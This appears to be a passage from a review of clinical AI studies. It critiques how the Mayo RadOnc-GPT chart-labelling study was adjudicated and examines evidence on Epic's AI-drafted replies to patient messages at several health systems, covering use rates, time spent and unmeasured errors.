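The prostate figures contain another slip. According to the text, both baseline errors were small recurrences in lymph nodes that the human reader had missed and the agent had reported. The agent's count of correctly identified recurrences should therefore rise from 37 to 39, but in the table it stays at 37 and the count of correct negatives rises by two. Correcting this would not change accuracy and would raise recall only from 92.5% to 92.9%.

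These discrepancies don't change the headline result much, but they do affect the paper's more interesting claim, about who made the mistakes. Baseline errors account for 63% of the mismatches according to the text and 52% according to the table. In their 2026 review, Ding and colleagues repeat that most mismatches came from the registry, without correcting the counts. They also give the number of patients in the outcome study as 895, apparently by adding the 500 from the retrieval test to the 395 whose outcomes the agent labelled.

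### Scoring the baseline

The same counts can be used to score the human labels. A baseline label counts as correct if the agent agreed with it or the expert decided the agent was wrong. In the next table, the first figure in each cell follows from the paper's results table, and the figure in brackets follows from its text.

| Task | Baseline labels | RadOnc-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw damage | 90.8% (89.1%) | 95.2% (96.9%) |
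| Prostate cancer recurrence | 97.5% (97.5%) | 95.0% (95.0%) |
| Head and neck cancer recurrence | 97.5% (96.3%) | 96.3% (97.5%) |
| All | 93.6% (92.3%) | 95.4% (96.7%) |

The researchers also report adjusted accuracies for the baseline. These match the bracketed figures for the two recurrence tasks, but for the jaw task the reported figure is 95.2%. That is the agent's score, and it can't be calculated for the baseline from either set of counts.

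The agent's overall lead comes entirely from labelling bone damage in the jaw. The baseline included only 30 of the 48 cases confirmed by adjudication, and the researchers attributed most of its errors to outdated or incorrect documentation. For recurrence, the human labels had four or five errors among 161 patients, and the agent's had six or seven. This difference of one to three patients is too small to favour either.

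Whether the agent beat the baseline overall depends on whether the table's counts or the text's are right. If the agent and the human were equally accurate, each of the 43 decided mismatches would be equally likely to be either one's error. A split at least as uneven as the table's 25 to 18 would then occur more than a third of the time, so the agent's lead could easily be chance. A split at least as uneven as the text's 30 to 13 would occur about one time in 70, so that lead probably isn't chance.

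The adjudication may also have favoured the agent. The researchers write that its detailed explanations helped the experts settle the mismatches, which implies that the experts read them. The old database labels came with no explanation, so the experts may have leaned towards the agent's label, especially in borderline cases. The researchers acknowledge that a panel could have decided some of the mismatches differently. A stricter test would hide which label came from the agent and have the expert read the chart before seeing any explanation.

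Experts also disagree about what counts as a recurrence. Chan, Palis and colleagues (2025), in *Quality of Cancer Recurrence Data in the National Cancer Database*, surveyed staff at accredited US cancer hospitals and received 565 completed responses. When staff judged whether a tumour was a recurrence or a new primary cancer, their answers conflicted between 25.5% and 40.8% of the time. Half cited poor documentation of recurrence as a problem, and two-thirds cited poor documentation of disease-free status. Some of the "errors" by RadOnc-GPT and the human reviewers in the Mayo study may be disagreements of this kind.

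### The 347 labels nobody re-read

The experts reviewed 48 charts. The researchers counted the other 347 labels as correct because the agent and the baseline agreed on them, so any error they shared went undetected.

If 5% of the agreed labels were wrong (about 17 patients), the agent's accuracy would fall from 95.4% to about 91%, and the baseline's from 93.6% to about 89%. The agent's perfect recall for jaw damage is even more sensitive to such errors. The agent and the baseline agreed that 167 patients had no jaw damage. If 5% of these patients did have it, the agent missed about eight cases, and its recall was 86% instead of 100%.

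The 5% is only an illustration, and the true share could be close to zero. The agent found every baseline case of jaw damage that was confirmed on adjudication, which would be unlikely if it often missed such cases. But the agent and the human reviewer read much the same chart. If a patient's dentist treated the exposed bone and the clinic never received the notes, both would answer "no damage", and their agreement would add no information.

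Random rulings would also have produced most of the improvement that the researchers report. If the experts had tossed a coin for each of the 48 mismatches, they would have ruled for the agent in about 24, and its accuracy would have risen from 87.8% to about 94%. The baseline's accuracy would have risen by the same amount.

Researchers who evaluate laboratory tests call this procedure discrepant analysis, or discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect standard and run a third test, the "resolver", only on the samples where the two differ. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, advises against discrepant analysis in most cases because its estimates are biased. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives an example of the procedure and its problems in an appendix to its *Statistical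 Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*.

Test developers can still investigate disagreements, provided they keep the findings out of the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reports the results of further tests on conflicting samples but leaves the original performance figures unchanged. When no true standard exists, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends that researchers use more modest terms, reporting "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" with the comparison test instead of sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity.

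Under these rules, the Mayo study's main result would be 87.8% agreement with the baseline, and the 25 or 30 baseline errors would be a separate, useful finding. A newer model than GPT-4o might make fewer mistakes, but adjudicating only the cases where it disagreed with the baseline would produce the same bias.

### When recurrence is rare

The study also had an unusually high share of patients with the outcome being labelled. According to the baseline, half of the prostate patients and 59% of the head and neck patients had a recurrence. Among all 390 patients in the final count, 35% had the relevant outcome. The share would usually be lower if a hospital ran the agent on everyone it had treated, so a larger proportion of the agent's positive labels would be wrong.

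After adjudication, the agent found 97% of real cases and wrongly flagged 14 of the 255 patients without the outcome, or 5.5%. Imagine that it performs equally well on 10,000 patients of whom 5% have had a recurrence:

| | Recurrence | No recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: recurrence | 485 | 522 |
| Agent: no recurrence | 15 | 8,978 |

Just over half of the 1,007 positive labels are false, compared with about one in ten in the study. Accuracy is almost unchanged at 94.6%, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem. If the labels went straight into a registry, the recorded recurrence rate would be 10%, twice the real rate.

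The same thing happens with simpler software. *Development and validation of case-finding algorithms for recurrence of breast cancer* describes a program that looked for recurrence in administrative data from Alberta, such as records of surgery and specialist visits. Among 598 patients, 20.2% had a recurrence. The program found 94.2% of them and correctly labelled 93.7% of the other patients as having no recurrence. Of its positive labels, 79.2% were correct. If only 5% of patients had a recurrence and the program detected and ruled out recurrence at the same rates, only about 44% of its positive labels would be correct.

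The Alberta researchers also made better use of disagreement. They ran a second, stricter program alongside the first and had people read the charts where the two conflicted. This kept sensitivity at 94.2% while requiring human review of only 7.5% of charts. The researchers could measure the result because they had validated the programs against chart review of the patients in the study, including those on whom the programs agreed.

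### Sampling the agreed labels

The Mayo researchers could have estimated an upper limit on the number of hidden errors by re-reading a random sample of the 347 charts where the labels agreed.

If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. If a share *p* of all labels is wrong, the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. The limit is 5% after 60 labels with no errors and 1% after 300. If the reviewer finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

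Sixty charts is only a little more than the 48 that the experts read anyway, and finding no errors in them would have made the 5% example above implausible. The same rule applies to the study's perfect scores. All 500 demographic records were correct, so the error rate is probably below 0.6%. But perfect recall on 48 cases of jaw damage is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%, even if the agent and baseline had no errors in common.

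Rare outcomes require much larger samples of negative labels. In the example of 10,000 patients, the agent labels 8,993 as free of recurrence. A reviewer who reads 300 of these charts and finds no errors can say that at most about 1% of the negative labels are wrong, which is 90 patients. If the agent had missed 90 recurrences and found 485, its recall would be 84%. To support a recall of 97%, the reviewer would need to read about 1,800 negative charts and find no errors. An agent with a true recall of 97% would probably fail this test, because 1,800 of its negative charts would contain three missed recurrences on average.

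A hospital can learn more from the same amount of review by sampling more heavily from patients whose outcomes are likely to be missed, such as those last treated several years ago or followed up at another hospital. It then has to weight the results to reflect these patients' true proportion.

*Validation of primary and outcome data quality*, the Swedish audit, sampled 400 women with a registered recurrence and 400 without one, and compared the registry with the medical records for the 747 who could be traced. The registry's sensitivity was 90% for recurrence of any kind, but only 47% for recurrence in nearby lymph nodes and other regional tissue. Most women in the full registry have no registered recurrence, so each one sampled represents many more, and sensitivity looks too high unless the researchers weight the sample to account for this. Still, an audit that examined only conflicts between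 two sources could not have found a recurrence that both had missed.

### The case for an agent as auditor

The Mayo researchers argue that an agent of this kind should favour recall over precision, because someone can check the chart and remove a false positive, but a false negative usually goes unnoticed because nobody has a reason to look. They also point out that missing a late complication such as jaw damage can have serious consequences. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* lists a very small study in which an older model, GPT-3.5, also had higher recall than precision. It looked for recurrence in 20 patients after lung tumour ablation, with 100% recall and 77% precision.

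The argument depends on someone reviewing the positives. Otherwise, false positives go unnoticed just as false negatives do, and when outcomes are rare, there are far more false positives.

To show how much registries miss, the researchers cite *Accuracy of a Cancer Registry Versus Clinical Care Team Chart Abstraction* (Sutton, Kamdem Talom and colleagues, 2024), which compared the Mayo Clinic's own registry with chart review by a radiation oncology team for 1,128 patients with head and neck cancer. The reviewers found recurrences in 293 patients. The registry listed recurrences in 183 patients, nearly all correctly, but captured only 61% of those the reviewers found. Its accuracy was still 89.4%, because most patients had no recurrence.

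The registry missed late recurrences in particular. The recurrences it recorded had appeared about 414 days after the start of radiotherapy, compared with about 1,007 days for those it missed. Much of this is due to how staff collect the data. Software searches incoming pathology reports for some 3,500 terms that could refer to cancer, and registrars examine the matches. They record any recurrence they come across, but the rules do not require them to look for one. They can easily miss a recurrence that shows only on a scan, with no biopsy. A researcher using this registry to compare two treatments would therefore see early failures but miss many late ones.

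The Mayo researchers compared the agent's 97.9% recall for head and neck recurrence with the registry's 61%, but acknowledged that the comparison is indirect. It also favors the agent, which was instructed to look for recurrence, while the registrars were not. People with the same task did much better than the registry. In a subgroup of 262 patients, Sutton and colleagues compared two clinical teams that had reviewed charts for recurrence. The radiation oncology team found 87.5% of recurrences, and the ear, nose and throat team found 93.2%. The agent missed one of 47 recurrences, so by the rule for samples with one error, its true recall could be as low as about 90%.

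Sutton and colleagues' study had the same weakness as the later one, because they discussed patients only when their three sources conflicted. But their radiation oncology reviewers searched more widely than the agent, reading scanned records from other hospitals and notes of phone calls. People who audit the agent's negative labels would need to check such records too, or they would miss whatever the agent's own sources lack.

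The strongest argument for using the agent as an auditor is that it directs reviewers to charts that are more likely to contain errors. In the Mayo study, experts read 48 of 395 charts and found at least 25 baseline errors, about one for every two charts they read. With randomly chosen charts, they would have found one of these errors in about every 16. Reviewers found errors at the highest rate for jaw damage, where the baseline was least accurate. For recurrence, only four or five of the 12 mismatches were baseline errors.

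Estimates by Sutton and colleagues suggest how much staff time this could save. The clinic adds about 45,000 cancer cases a year, and one registrar can check 438 charts for recurrence in a week. Reviewing every patient each year for eight years after treatment would take 18 more full-time staff. If the agent read the charts first and flagged one patient in ten, as in the 5% example, reviewing the flagged charts would take about two. Checking 1,800 negative charts would add roughly four weeks of one person's work. This assumes that results for two kinds of cancer carry over to all the others, and that a registrar can judge a chart in five or six minutes, whereas the reviewers in the cardiac study needed two hours.

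Some other evidence suggests that models are good at spotting mistakes in records. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports a test with simulated discharge summaries in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the planted errors and oncology specialists found 47.8% on average. This result may not apply to missed recurrences, because the planted errors, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen, were written in the summaries, while the only trace of a missed recurrence in a chart may be a scan that nobody followed up.

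Beyond auditing, the Mayo researchers envisage agents that run every night and update registries in real time, although they did not test how staff would resolve conflicts between the agent and the record in daily use. If the agent only flags conflicts, a registrar can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but if it overwrites the registry, each false alarm adds a recurrence that never happened and erases the old label that would have exposed the conflict, unless the hospital has kept a copy.

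## Epic's draft replies in daily use at four health systems

Both RadOnc-GPT studies used old records, but the evidence on Epic's built-in drafting tool comes from daily use. Since 2023, hospitals have shown its drafts to clinicians answering their own patients, and the record system logs which button each clinician clicked and when.

Studies at Stanford, San Diego, New York and Groningen in the Netherlands followed 389 of these clinicians in 2023 and 2024. They found that the tool saved little or no time, although clinicians at Stanford reported a much lighter workload. Nearly 15,000 doctors and assistants at over 150 US health systems use the tool, according to EMARKETER's *Physicians are using genAI to respond to their patients’ MyChart messages*, which cites the *New York Times*.

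### How a message becomes a draft

Epic's tool drafts replies from a fixed set of data. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the version Stanford used in the summer of 2023. When a patient's message arrived, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model, sorted it into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt. The software added the patient's message, the last clinic note and selected data such as age, department and allergies to the prompt, and GPT-4 wrote the draft. The clinician saw the message and the draft together, with buttons to start from the draft or from a blank reply.

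At San Diego, the draft usually appeared within a minute of the message. If it took more than four minutes, the physician saw the message without one.

Stanford left out messages that were not in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. About 75% of the messages that clinicians answered had a draft, and most of the others fell under these exclusions.

The information the model receives varies between hospitals. At Groningen it included the medication list and future appointments. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* analyzed drafts in a primary care setting where the model received medications but no clinic notes. Without the notes, the model has no record of what the doctor and patient agreed at the last visit unless the patient mentions it.

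Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* that a team of medical and technical experts wrote the Groningen prompts and tested each revision on at least 20 old messages per category. Six physicians then tried the tool for three months in a dummy version of the record. The clinicians who used the tool could not see the prompts, and an agreement with Epic prevents the hospital from publishing them. If the drafts keep suggesting appointments, a clinician can't tell whether the prompt is the reason.

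Groningen's clinicians had to open a draft as a reply before they could send it to the patient. San Diego also added a line by default telling the patient that the named physician had "reviewed and edited" the message. In one published example, that line was already at the end of the draft before the physician had made any changes.

### How often clinicians started from a draft

The New York figures come from *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of audit logs. The San Diego figures come from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024).

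| Health system | Period | Staff with drafts | Started from the draft | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | July–August 2023 | 162 | 20% | No significant change |
| San Diego | Summer 2023 | 52 | Not an outcome | 21.8% more reading, no significant change in writing |
| New York | October 2023–August 2024 | 75 | 19.4% | Median 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
| Groningen | March–June 2024 | 100 | 58% | Median 153 seconds with a draft largely kept, 157 from blank |

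Stanford's 20% is the average of each clinician's own rate, so a pharmacist with 17 drafts counts as much as a nurse with 190. The rate across all drafts is lower, because clinicians started from roughly 1,390 of the 9,621 available, or 14%. Replies that started from a draft made up about one in nine of all the replies they sent. Ten gastroenterology nurses accounted for almost a third of the drafts used, while the 58 physicians and advanced practice providers in the same specialty used about 64 in total over five weeks.

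Groningen's 58% also includes many replies that kept little of the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared each draft with the message the clinician sent, and less than 10% of the text matched in 302 of the 529 replies that began from a draft. The researchers suggest that some clinicians clicked the wrong button. Clinicians kept a substantial part of the draft in the other 227, or 25% of all 919 replies. In those, a median of 86% of the draft's words appeared in the final message.

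Use also varied between departments at Groningen, although all had the same prompts. Orthopaedic surgeons started from the draft for all of their replies, neurologists for 95% and oncologists for 21%. Some of these figures are based on very few messages (27 in orthopaedics).

Other hospitals had similar results with GPT-4. Hu and colleagues list one deployment with 21,323 drafts and a use rate of 12%. In another, the rate rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at a later follow-up, after 17 nurses had joined the 27 physicians. Clinicians there sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

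### Time spent on each reply

The San Diego study has the strongest design of the four. Tai-Seale and colleagues recruited 52 primary care physicians and randomly assigned 25 to get drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments, who had not volunteered, worked without drafts throughout.

Across 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to reply (95% interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Their writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance (95% interval from 16.6% less to 6.2% more). Before the pilot, the volunteers' median was about 26 seconds of reading and 70 of writing, so the changes amount to roughly six seconds more reading and four seconds less writing. The researchers had planned the study around a 20% cut in the time spent answering messages, but the interval for writing time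 rules out a cut that large.

The drafts may not explain all of the increase in reading time. In the group still waiting for drafts, median reading time rose from 25 to 29 seconds, nearly as much as in the group that had them (26 to 31). Perhaps the volunteers read more carefully because they were in a study. The drafts' effect on reply length is clearer. Over the same three weeks, the median reply grew from 214 to 304 characters with drafts and shrank from 276 to 252 without them.

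At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues compared the five weeks of the pilot with five weeks shortly before it, with no control group. The average time per reply rose by 11.8 seconds, and a rough 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from a 6-second decrease to a 29-second increase. This average covers all replies, few of which clinicians had started from a draft. Even if each used draft had saved half a minute, the average would have fallen by less than five seconds. The study therefore shows that the tool did not noticeably reduce inbox work overall, but it can't show whether using a draft saves time.

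In the Groningen study, clinicians who started from a blank reply spent a median of 34 seconds reading and 88 writing. Those who kept a substantial part of the draft spent 53 seconds reading and 74 writing. The total times, 157 and 153 seconds, did not differ significantly. When clinicians opened a draft and then discarded nearly all of it, the median total was 171 seconds.

The comparison is not a fair one, because clinicians chose which messages to answer from a draft. If they chose the easier messages, drafts look faster than they are. Replies were also longer with a draft, at 54 words compared with 34 without, though they took about the same time. The extra length is a benefit if patients needed it, but the study did not survey patients.

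The abstract of the New York study reports that drafts shortened "turnaround time" by 6.76%. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the medians behind this figure as 331 and 355 seconds, a difference of 24 seconds. Times this short presumably measure how long staff worked on a reply rather than how long the patient waited for it.

Staff could also lose this saving by looking at drafts they don't use, since the tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response. For every 100 messages, staff would answer 20, about four of them from a draft. At 24 seconds each, those four drafts would save about 96 seconds. Spending one extra second looking at the draft for each of the other 96 messages would cancel the saving. NYU Tandon acknowledges that time spent reviewing drafts often offset the gain.

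### Less strain without less time

Stanford's most encouraging result came from a survey that Garcia and colleagues gave clinicians before and after the pilot. They asked about the mental effort of working in the record, using a short version of NASA's workload questionnaire. Among the 73 clinicians who answered both times, the average task load fell from 61.31 to 47.26 on a scale from 0 to 100. Work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Both changes were statistically significant.

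A draft could make work feel easier without reducing the time it takes. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that starting a reply from existing text may take less mental effort, though they did not measure this. Their timings fit the idea, since clinicians with a usable draft spent a larger share of their time reading and a smaller share writing. Clinicians may also spend the time they save on a fuller reply. In a survey at another hospital, listed by Hu and colleagues, 72% of clinicians thought drafts could reduce their cognitive load, while 41% thought drafts could reduce time in the in-basket.

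But the drafts probably do not explain all of the relief at Stanford. The gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice providers hardly used them, and their answers on whether they would recommend the tool were negative on balance. Their task load still fell by 16 points, from 64.74 to 48.46. Primary care physicians and advanced practice providers used about ten drafts each, and their task load fell by only eight points. Even if the 21 gastroenterology respondents had used all 64 of their group's drafts, they would have used only about three each in five weeks.

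Perhaps some of them found it helpful to read a draft before writing their own reply, which the logs would record as not using it. More likely, something else contributed. The second survey came in August, when a clinic may be quieter than in June, and clinicians who had agreed to try a tool meant to reduce burnout may have expected to feel better. Fewer than half of the 162 answered both surveys. A control group answering the same questions would have helped separate these explanations.

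Clinicians' impressions of time saved were also unreliable. Stanford's respondents tended to agree before the pilot that drafts would save time, and agreed almost as strongly afterwards (2.23 and 2.29 on a five-point scale where 1 is the strongest agreement), but the logs for the wider group show no saving.

UC San Diego went further than its data when it announced the results in *Study reveals AI enhances physician patient communication*. In the announcement, the paper's senior author, Christopher Longhurst, takes the longer replies as a sign of higher quality and says that the help "lowered cognitive burden". The paper's four outcomes were reading time, writing time, reply length and willingness to recommend the tool, and none of them measures cognitive burden. Length is also a poor measure of quality, because a reply can be longer either because it explains more or because the physician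 left in the draft's pleasantries.

### Two readings of low use

If clinicians reject four out of five drafts, they may be catching the bad ones, in which case low use is a sign that review works. Or most drafts may be acceptable but unhelpful, for example because a clinician can type "Yes, keep taking it" faster than they can read a paragraph.

Two of San Diego's published examples support the idea that clinicians filter the drafts. One draft told a patient with joint pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked the patient to come for an examination first. In another draft, the model offered to prescribe the 1.75 mg dose that a pharmacy had in stock. The physician replaced the offer with a question about side effects because the dose was fairly high. The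 physicians started from the draft both times, so a measure based on clicks would count both drafts as successes.

Other evidence also suggests that many drafts fell short. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* examined 139 drafts answering general messages and found that 40% had weaknesses in delivering information and 37% had weaknesses in gathering it, such as failing to ask the right follow-up question. In New York, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its prompts, which suggests that clinicians used the drafts more when the drafts were better.

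But draft quality cannot fully explain how often clinicians use the drafts. In the blinded New York comparison by Small and colleagues, physicians preferred 69% of GPT-4's drafts to a blank page. Staff at the same health system started from only 19.4% of the drafts in their own in-baskets. Part of the gap comes from the comparison's sample, which left out many messages that depended on the chart. The raters also had to read every draft, while a clinician with a full inbox can ignore them. In one deployment described by Hu and colleagues, new prompts led to fewer "thumbs down" ratings but no change in use.

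Use of the drafts also depends on clinicians' habits and the type of message. Clinicians at Stanford differed widely even within the same specialty and role. Physicians in New York preferred shorter drafts than support staff did. At Groningen, clinicians who chose a blank reply wrote a median of 34 words, compared with 49 in the drafts they turned down. For many of those messages, even an accurate draft would have been too long to be useful.

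Researchers could separate the two readings by having experts grade a random sample of drafts against the chart without knowing which ones clinicians had used. If clinicians filter well, the rejected drafts should contain many more errors than the accepted ones. If both groups contain about the same number, clinicians are choosing by length, tone or habit, and low use does not protect patients. The use rates, editing scores and timings from these four hospitals cannot show which reading is right. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues write that their adoption figures are a sign of safe use, but high adoption could just as well mean that clinicians had stopped reading critically.

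### The rollout at Columbia

A later and much larger deployment was at Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which introduced Epic's drafts in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *JAMA Network Open* study of 983,154 first replies that 1,542 clinicians there sent between March 2023 and May 2025. The introduction of drafts was associated with an 8.6% increase in turnaround time, but turnaround was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft.

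News about the study can therefore sound contradictory. Yesil warns in the headline that the drafts do not always save time, while Overton (2026) leads with the faster replies in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*. The study found both effects. The 8.6% is the change after the tool became available, whether or not anyone clicked on a draft, while the 29.5% covers only the replies for which a clinician chose to use one.

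The drafts may not have caused either change. Clinicians probably use drafts for straightforward messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway, so the 29.5% probably overstates the benefit. The 8.6% may partly reflect rising message volumes, which can lengthen the queue with or without a drafting tool. It could also include the time clinicians spend reading drafts they don't use, a drawback that the San Diego study suggested.

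If introducing drafts slowed every reply by 8.6%, and using a draft then cut the time by 29.5%, the average reply would get faster only when clinicians used drafts for more than about 27% of replies. Use at Stanford and New York was well below that. If the 8.6% is instead an average that already includes the faster replies from drafts, the remaining replies must have slowed by more than 8.6%.

The drafts did not reduce after-hours work overall (the change of 0.61 percentage points was not statistically significant). Using a draft was associated with fewer after-hours replies to daytime questions about test results (3.67 percentage points) and more after-hours replies to messages that arrived outside working hours (4.52 points). Yesil thinks a ready-made draft makes it easier for doctors to answer from home. Patients then get faster replies, but doctors work longer days. These results changed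 with the definition of working hours, so they are less certain than the turnaround figures.

### Which edits take the time

A second study from autumn 2026 looks at what physicians change in the drafts. According to Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, Poursoltan and colleagues found that messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, while edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

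A hospital could reduce the scheduling edits by giving the model the clinic's calendar or by telling it not to propose appointments. Physicians in San Diego had already complained in 2023 that the drafts recommended appointments too often. A change like this might save the most time and carry little risk. Edits that interpret a result require the physician to open the chart and think. Some of that time is spent on review that the patient depends on, so a hospital should not treat all of it as waste.

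Time savings also depend on how much of a draft physicians keep. Editing a draft may take them longer than writing the reply themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

The results from 2023 and 2024 date from the GPT-4 period and are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do. In the 2026 comparison by Cao and colleagues, clinicians rated Epic's drafts well below those from in-house systems running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Epic's drafts may have been some way behind what even somewhat newer models could produce. Clinicians might use more drafts and edit them less if the drafts were better.

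Some of the findings depend less on the model. Staff will still lose time if the tool drafts replies to messages that need none, and a clinician still has to read a draft before rejecting it. Checking a reply against the chart takes just as long with a stronger model. Clinicians may also find it harder to keep checking carefully, because someone who has found no mistake in the last 50 drafts has less reason to look for one in the next.

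### Errors that reached patients

The most important gap in the evidence is that neither the four studies nor the one from Columbia counted the wrong statements in the replies that patients received. The logs record that a clinician opened, edited and sent a draft, but not whether the dose was right or whether a symptom needed urgent care.

Without that information, good and bad review can look the same. A clinician who sends a draft after 20 seconds has saved time if the draft was correct, but has failed to review it properly if it contained an error. A hospital that judged the tool by speed alone would count both cases as successes. It would also count San Diego's longer reading times against the tool, although clinicians may have spent some of that extra time checking the drafts.

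The way researchers measured time makes careful checking even harder to detect. At Stanford and San Diego, reading time began when the clinician last opened the message before replying. If a clinician read the message, spent four minutes in the chart and then reopened the message, those four minutes would not count. The Groningen researchers excluded messages with more than ten minutes of reading or six of writing, because such long times usually reflect interruptions. This is reasonable for estimating a typical time, but it could remove the replies that someone checked most thoroughly.

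Some errors probably got through. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts. The errors were deliberate, so the experiment didn't measure how often Epic's drafts were wrong in practice.

Hospitals already have the records they need to measure how often replies that began as drafts contain serious errors. They have the patient's message, the draft, the reply and the chart, and they can see whether the patient wrote again, telephoned or came to the emergency department. Stanford's clinicians sent about 1,390 replies that began as drafts. If independent reviewers had checked a random 300 of these against the chart and found no serious errors, the serious error rate would probably have been below 1%, or at most about 14 replies in the whole pilot. The reviewers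 would also need to check some replies written from scratch for comparison, since clinicians make mistakes in those too.

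## How much editing a draft needs: two studies from 2026

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how much editing drafts need, but they meant different things by editing, and their results seem to conflict. At the Mayo Clinic, clinicians judged that about 70% of the drafts from two in-house systems needed no editing. At Dartmouth, researchers estimated that the best model they tested would reduce clinicians' editing by only about a quarter. Both studies included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference.

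### Three drafts for each Mayo message

In October 2026, Cao and colleagues published a comparison of three drafts for each of 51 messages that patients had sent to Mayo's radiation oncology department early that year. Epic's tool wrote one draft from selected data and the vendor's own prompts. The other two drafts came from systems that the clinic runs itself. In both, a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched Epic and the radiotherapy database Aria for relevant records, and a larger model (GPT-4.1 in one system, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other) used the results to write the reply.

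Six clinicians rated every draft: a physician, three residents or fellows, an advanced practice provider and a nurse. They saw the drafts in random order, did not know which system had written each one, and could open the patient's record.

| | Epic | GPT-4.1 system | Gemini 2.5 Pro system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.39 |
| Editing effort (1 = none, 4 = major) | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
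| Judged to need no editing | About 28% | About 70% | About 70% |

The GPT-4.1 system scored 1.33 points higher than Epic on quality (95% interval 1.18 to 1.47), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The two in-house systems did not differ significantly from each other.

The percentages in the last row appear to be shares of individual ratings, and six clinicians rated each draft. If 70% of the ratings were "no editing", the share of drafts that all six would have sent unchanged could be anywhere from zero to 70%, depending on how often they objected to the same drafts.

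All three systems did worse on messages that the clinicians found harder. For each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale, the completeness score of Epic's drafts fell by 0.26, or about one point from the easiest messages to the hardest. The in-house systems' scores hardly changed (0.04 and 0.01 per point of difficulty). The expected editing also rose with difficulty, and this rise did not differ significantly between the systems. A better system reduced the editing overall, but hard messages still needed more of it than easy ones.

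Cao and colleagues can't say why Epic's drafts scored lower, because the systems differed in their models, prompts and access to records. Some reviewers complained that Epic's drafts acknowledged the patient's worry and offered reassurance without answering the question. The vagueness may be deliberate, since a vague reply is less likely to contain unsupported advice. The in-house prompts had fewer restrictions, and the researchers had chosen the models and prompts after trying them on 24 other Mayo messages. The study therefore compares systems tuned for one department with a product that has to work in many.

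### What the Mayo ratings leave out

The 51 messages were not typical of an in-basket. GPT-4.1, which also wrote a third of the drafts, first screened out simple administrative requests and questions that required live data, such as the current schedule. An experienced radiation oncologist reviewed the rest. The researchers also excluded messages that depended on an earlier conversation, an attached image or anything else the models couldn't see. A tool in daily use receives those messages too, and it may write a confident reply without the missing information. Drafts from the in-house systems might therefore need much more editing in daily use.

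The survey also left out the replies that staff had sent, so the score of 4.39 can't be used to judge whether the drafts were better or worse than the clinic's own work. Cao and colleagues included the staff's replies in an automated comparison, which used a language classifier to estimate how likely each reply was to contradict the patient's message. The average was about 20% for the staff and between 1% and 3% for the three systems. The researchers warn against reading these figures as clinical errors. A clinician may have good reason to contradict a patient, for example by telling them that a symptom has nothing to do with radiation.

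The clinicians agreed least about correctness, with an average kappa of 0.25, compared with 0.61 for empathy. In the earlier Mayo study of prostate cancer messages, the graders agreed more about correctness than about empathy. Some of the disagreement in the newer study may not matter, because the clinicians' scores often differed by no more than a point. But one clinician's correctness score is still a poor guide to the score another would give the same draft.

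The clinicians' jobs may explain some of the disagreement. On average, the nurse found the messages harder than the other clinicians did, and often commented that someone should discuss the reply with the treating physician before sending it. A nurse may need to consult a physician about a draft that a physician could send without editing.

Despite the high ratings, some drafts contained mistakes. In one prostate cancer case, all three systems recommended a PSA test (a blood test used to monitor prostate cancer) every six months, which was wrong for that patient. A Gemini draft mentioned a medicine that was not in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a PSA test. Cao and colleagues took these examples from free-text comments and did not check every draft for errors, so the total number of errors is unknown.

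A physician's review also found that one reply drew on information recorded after the patient's message, although Cao and colleagues had told the in-house systems to use only earlier information. They report this finding, but their list of limitations states that the review found no such case. Removing the two messages under suspicion changed the average scores by at most 0.02, so the main result stands. The risk applies to any test on old records, because a draft can look unusually perceptive if the model has seen what happened next. They suggest saving a copy of the record when each message arrives.

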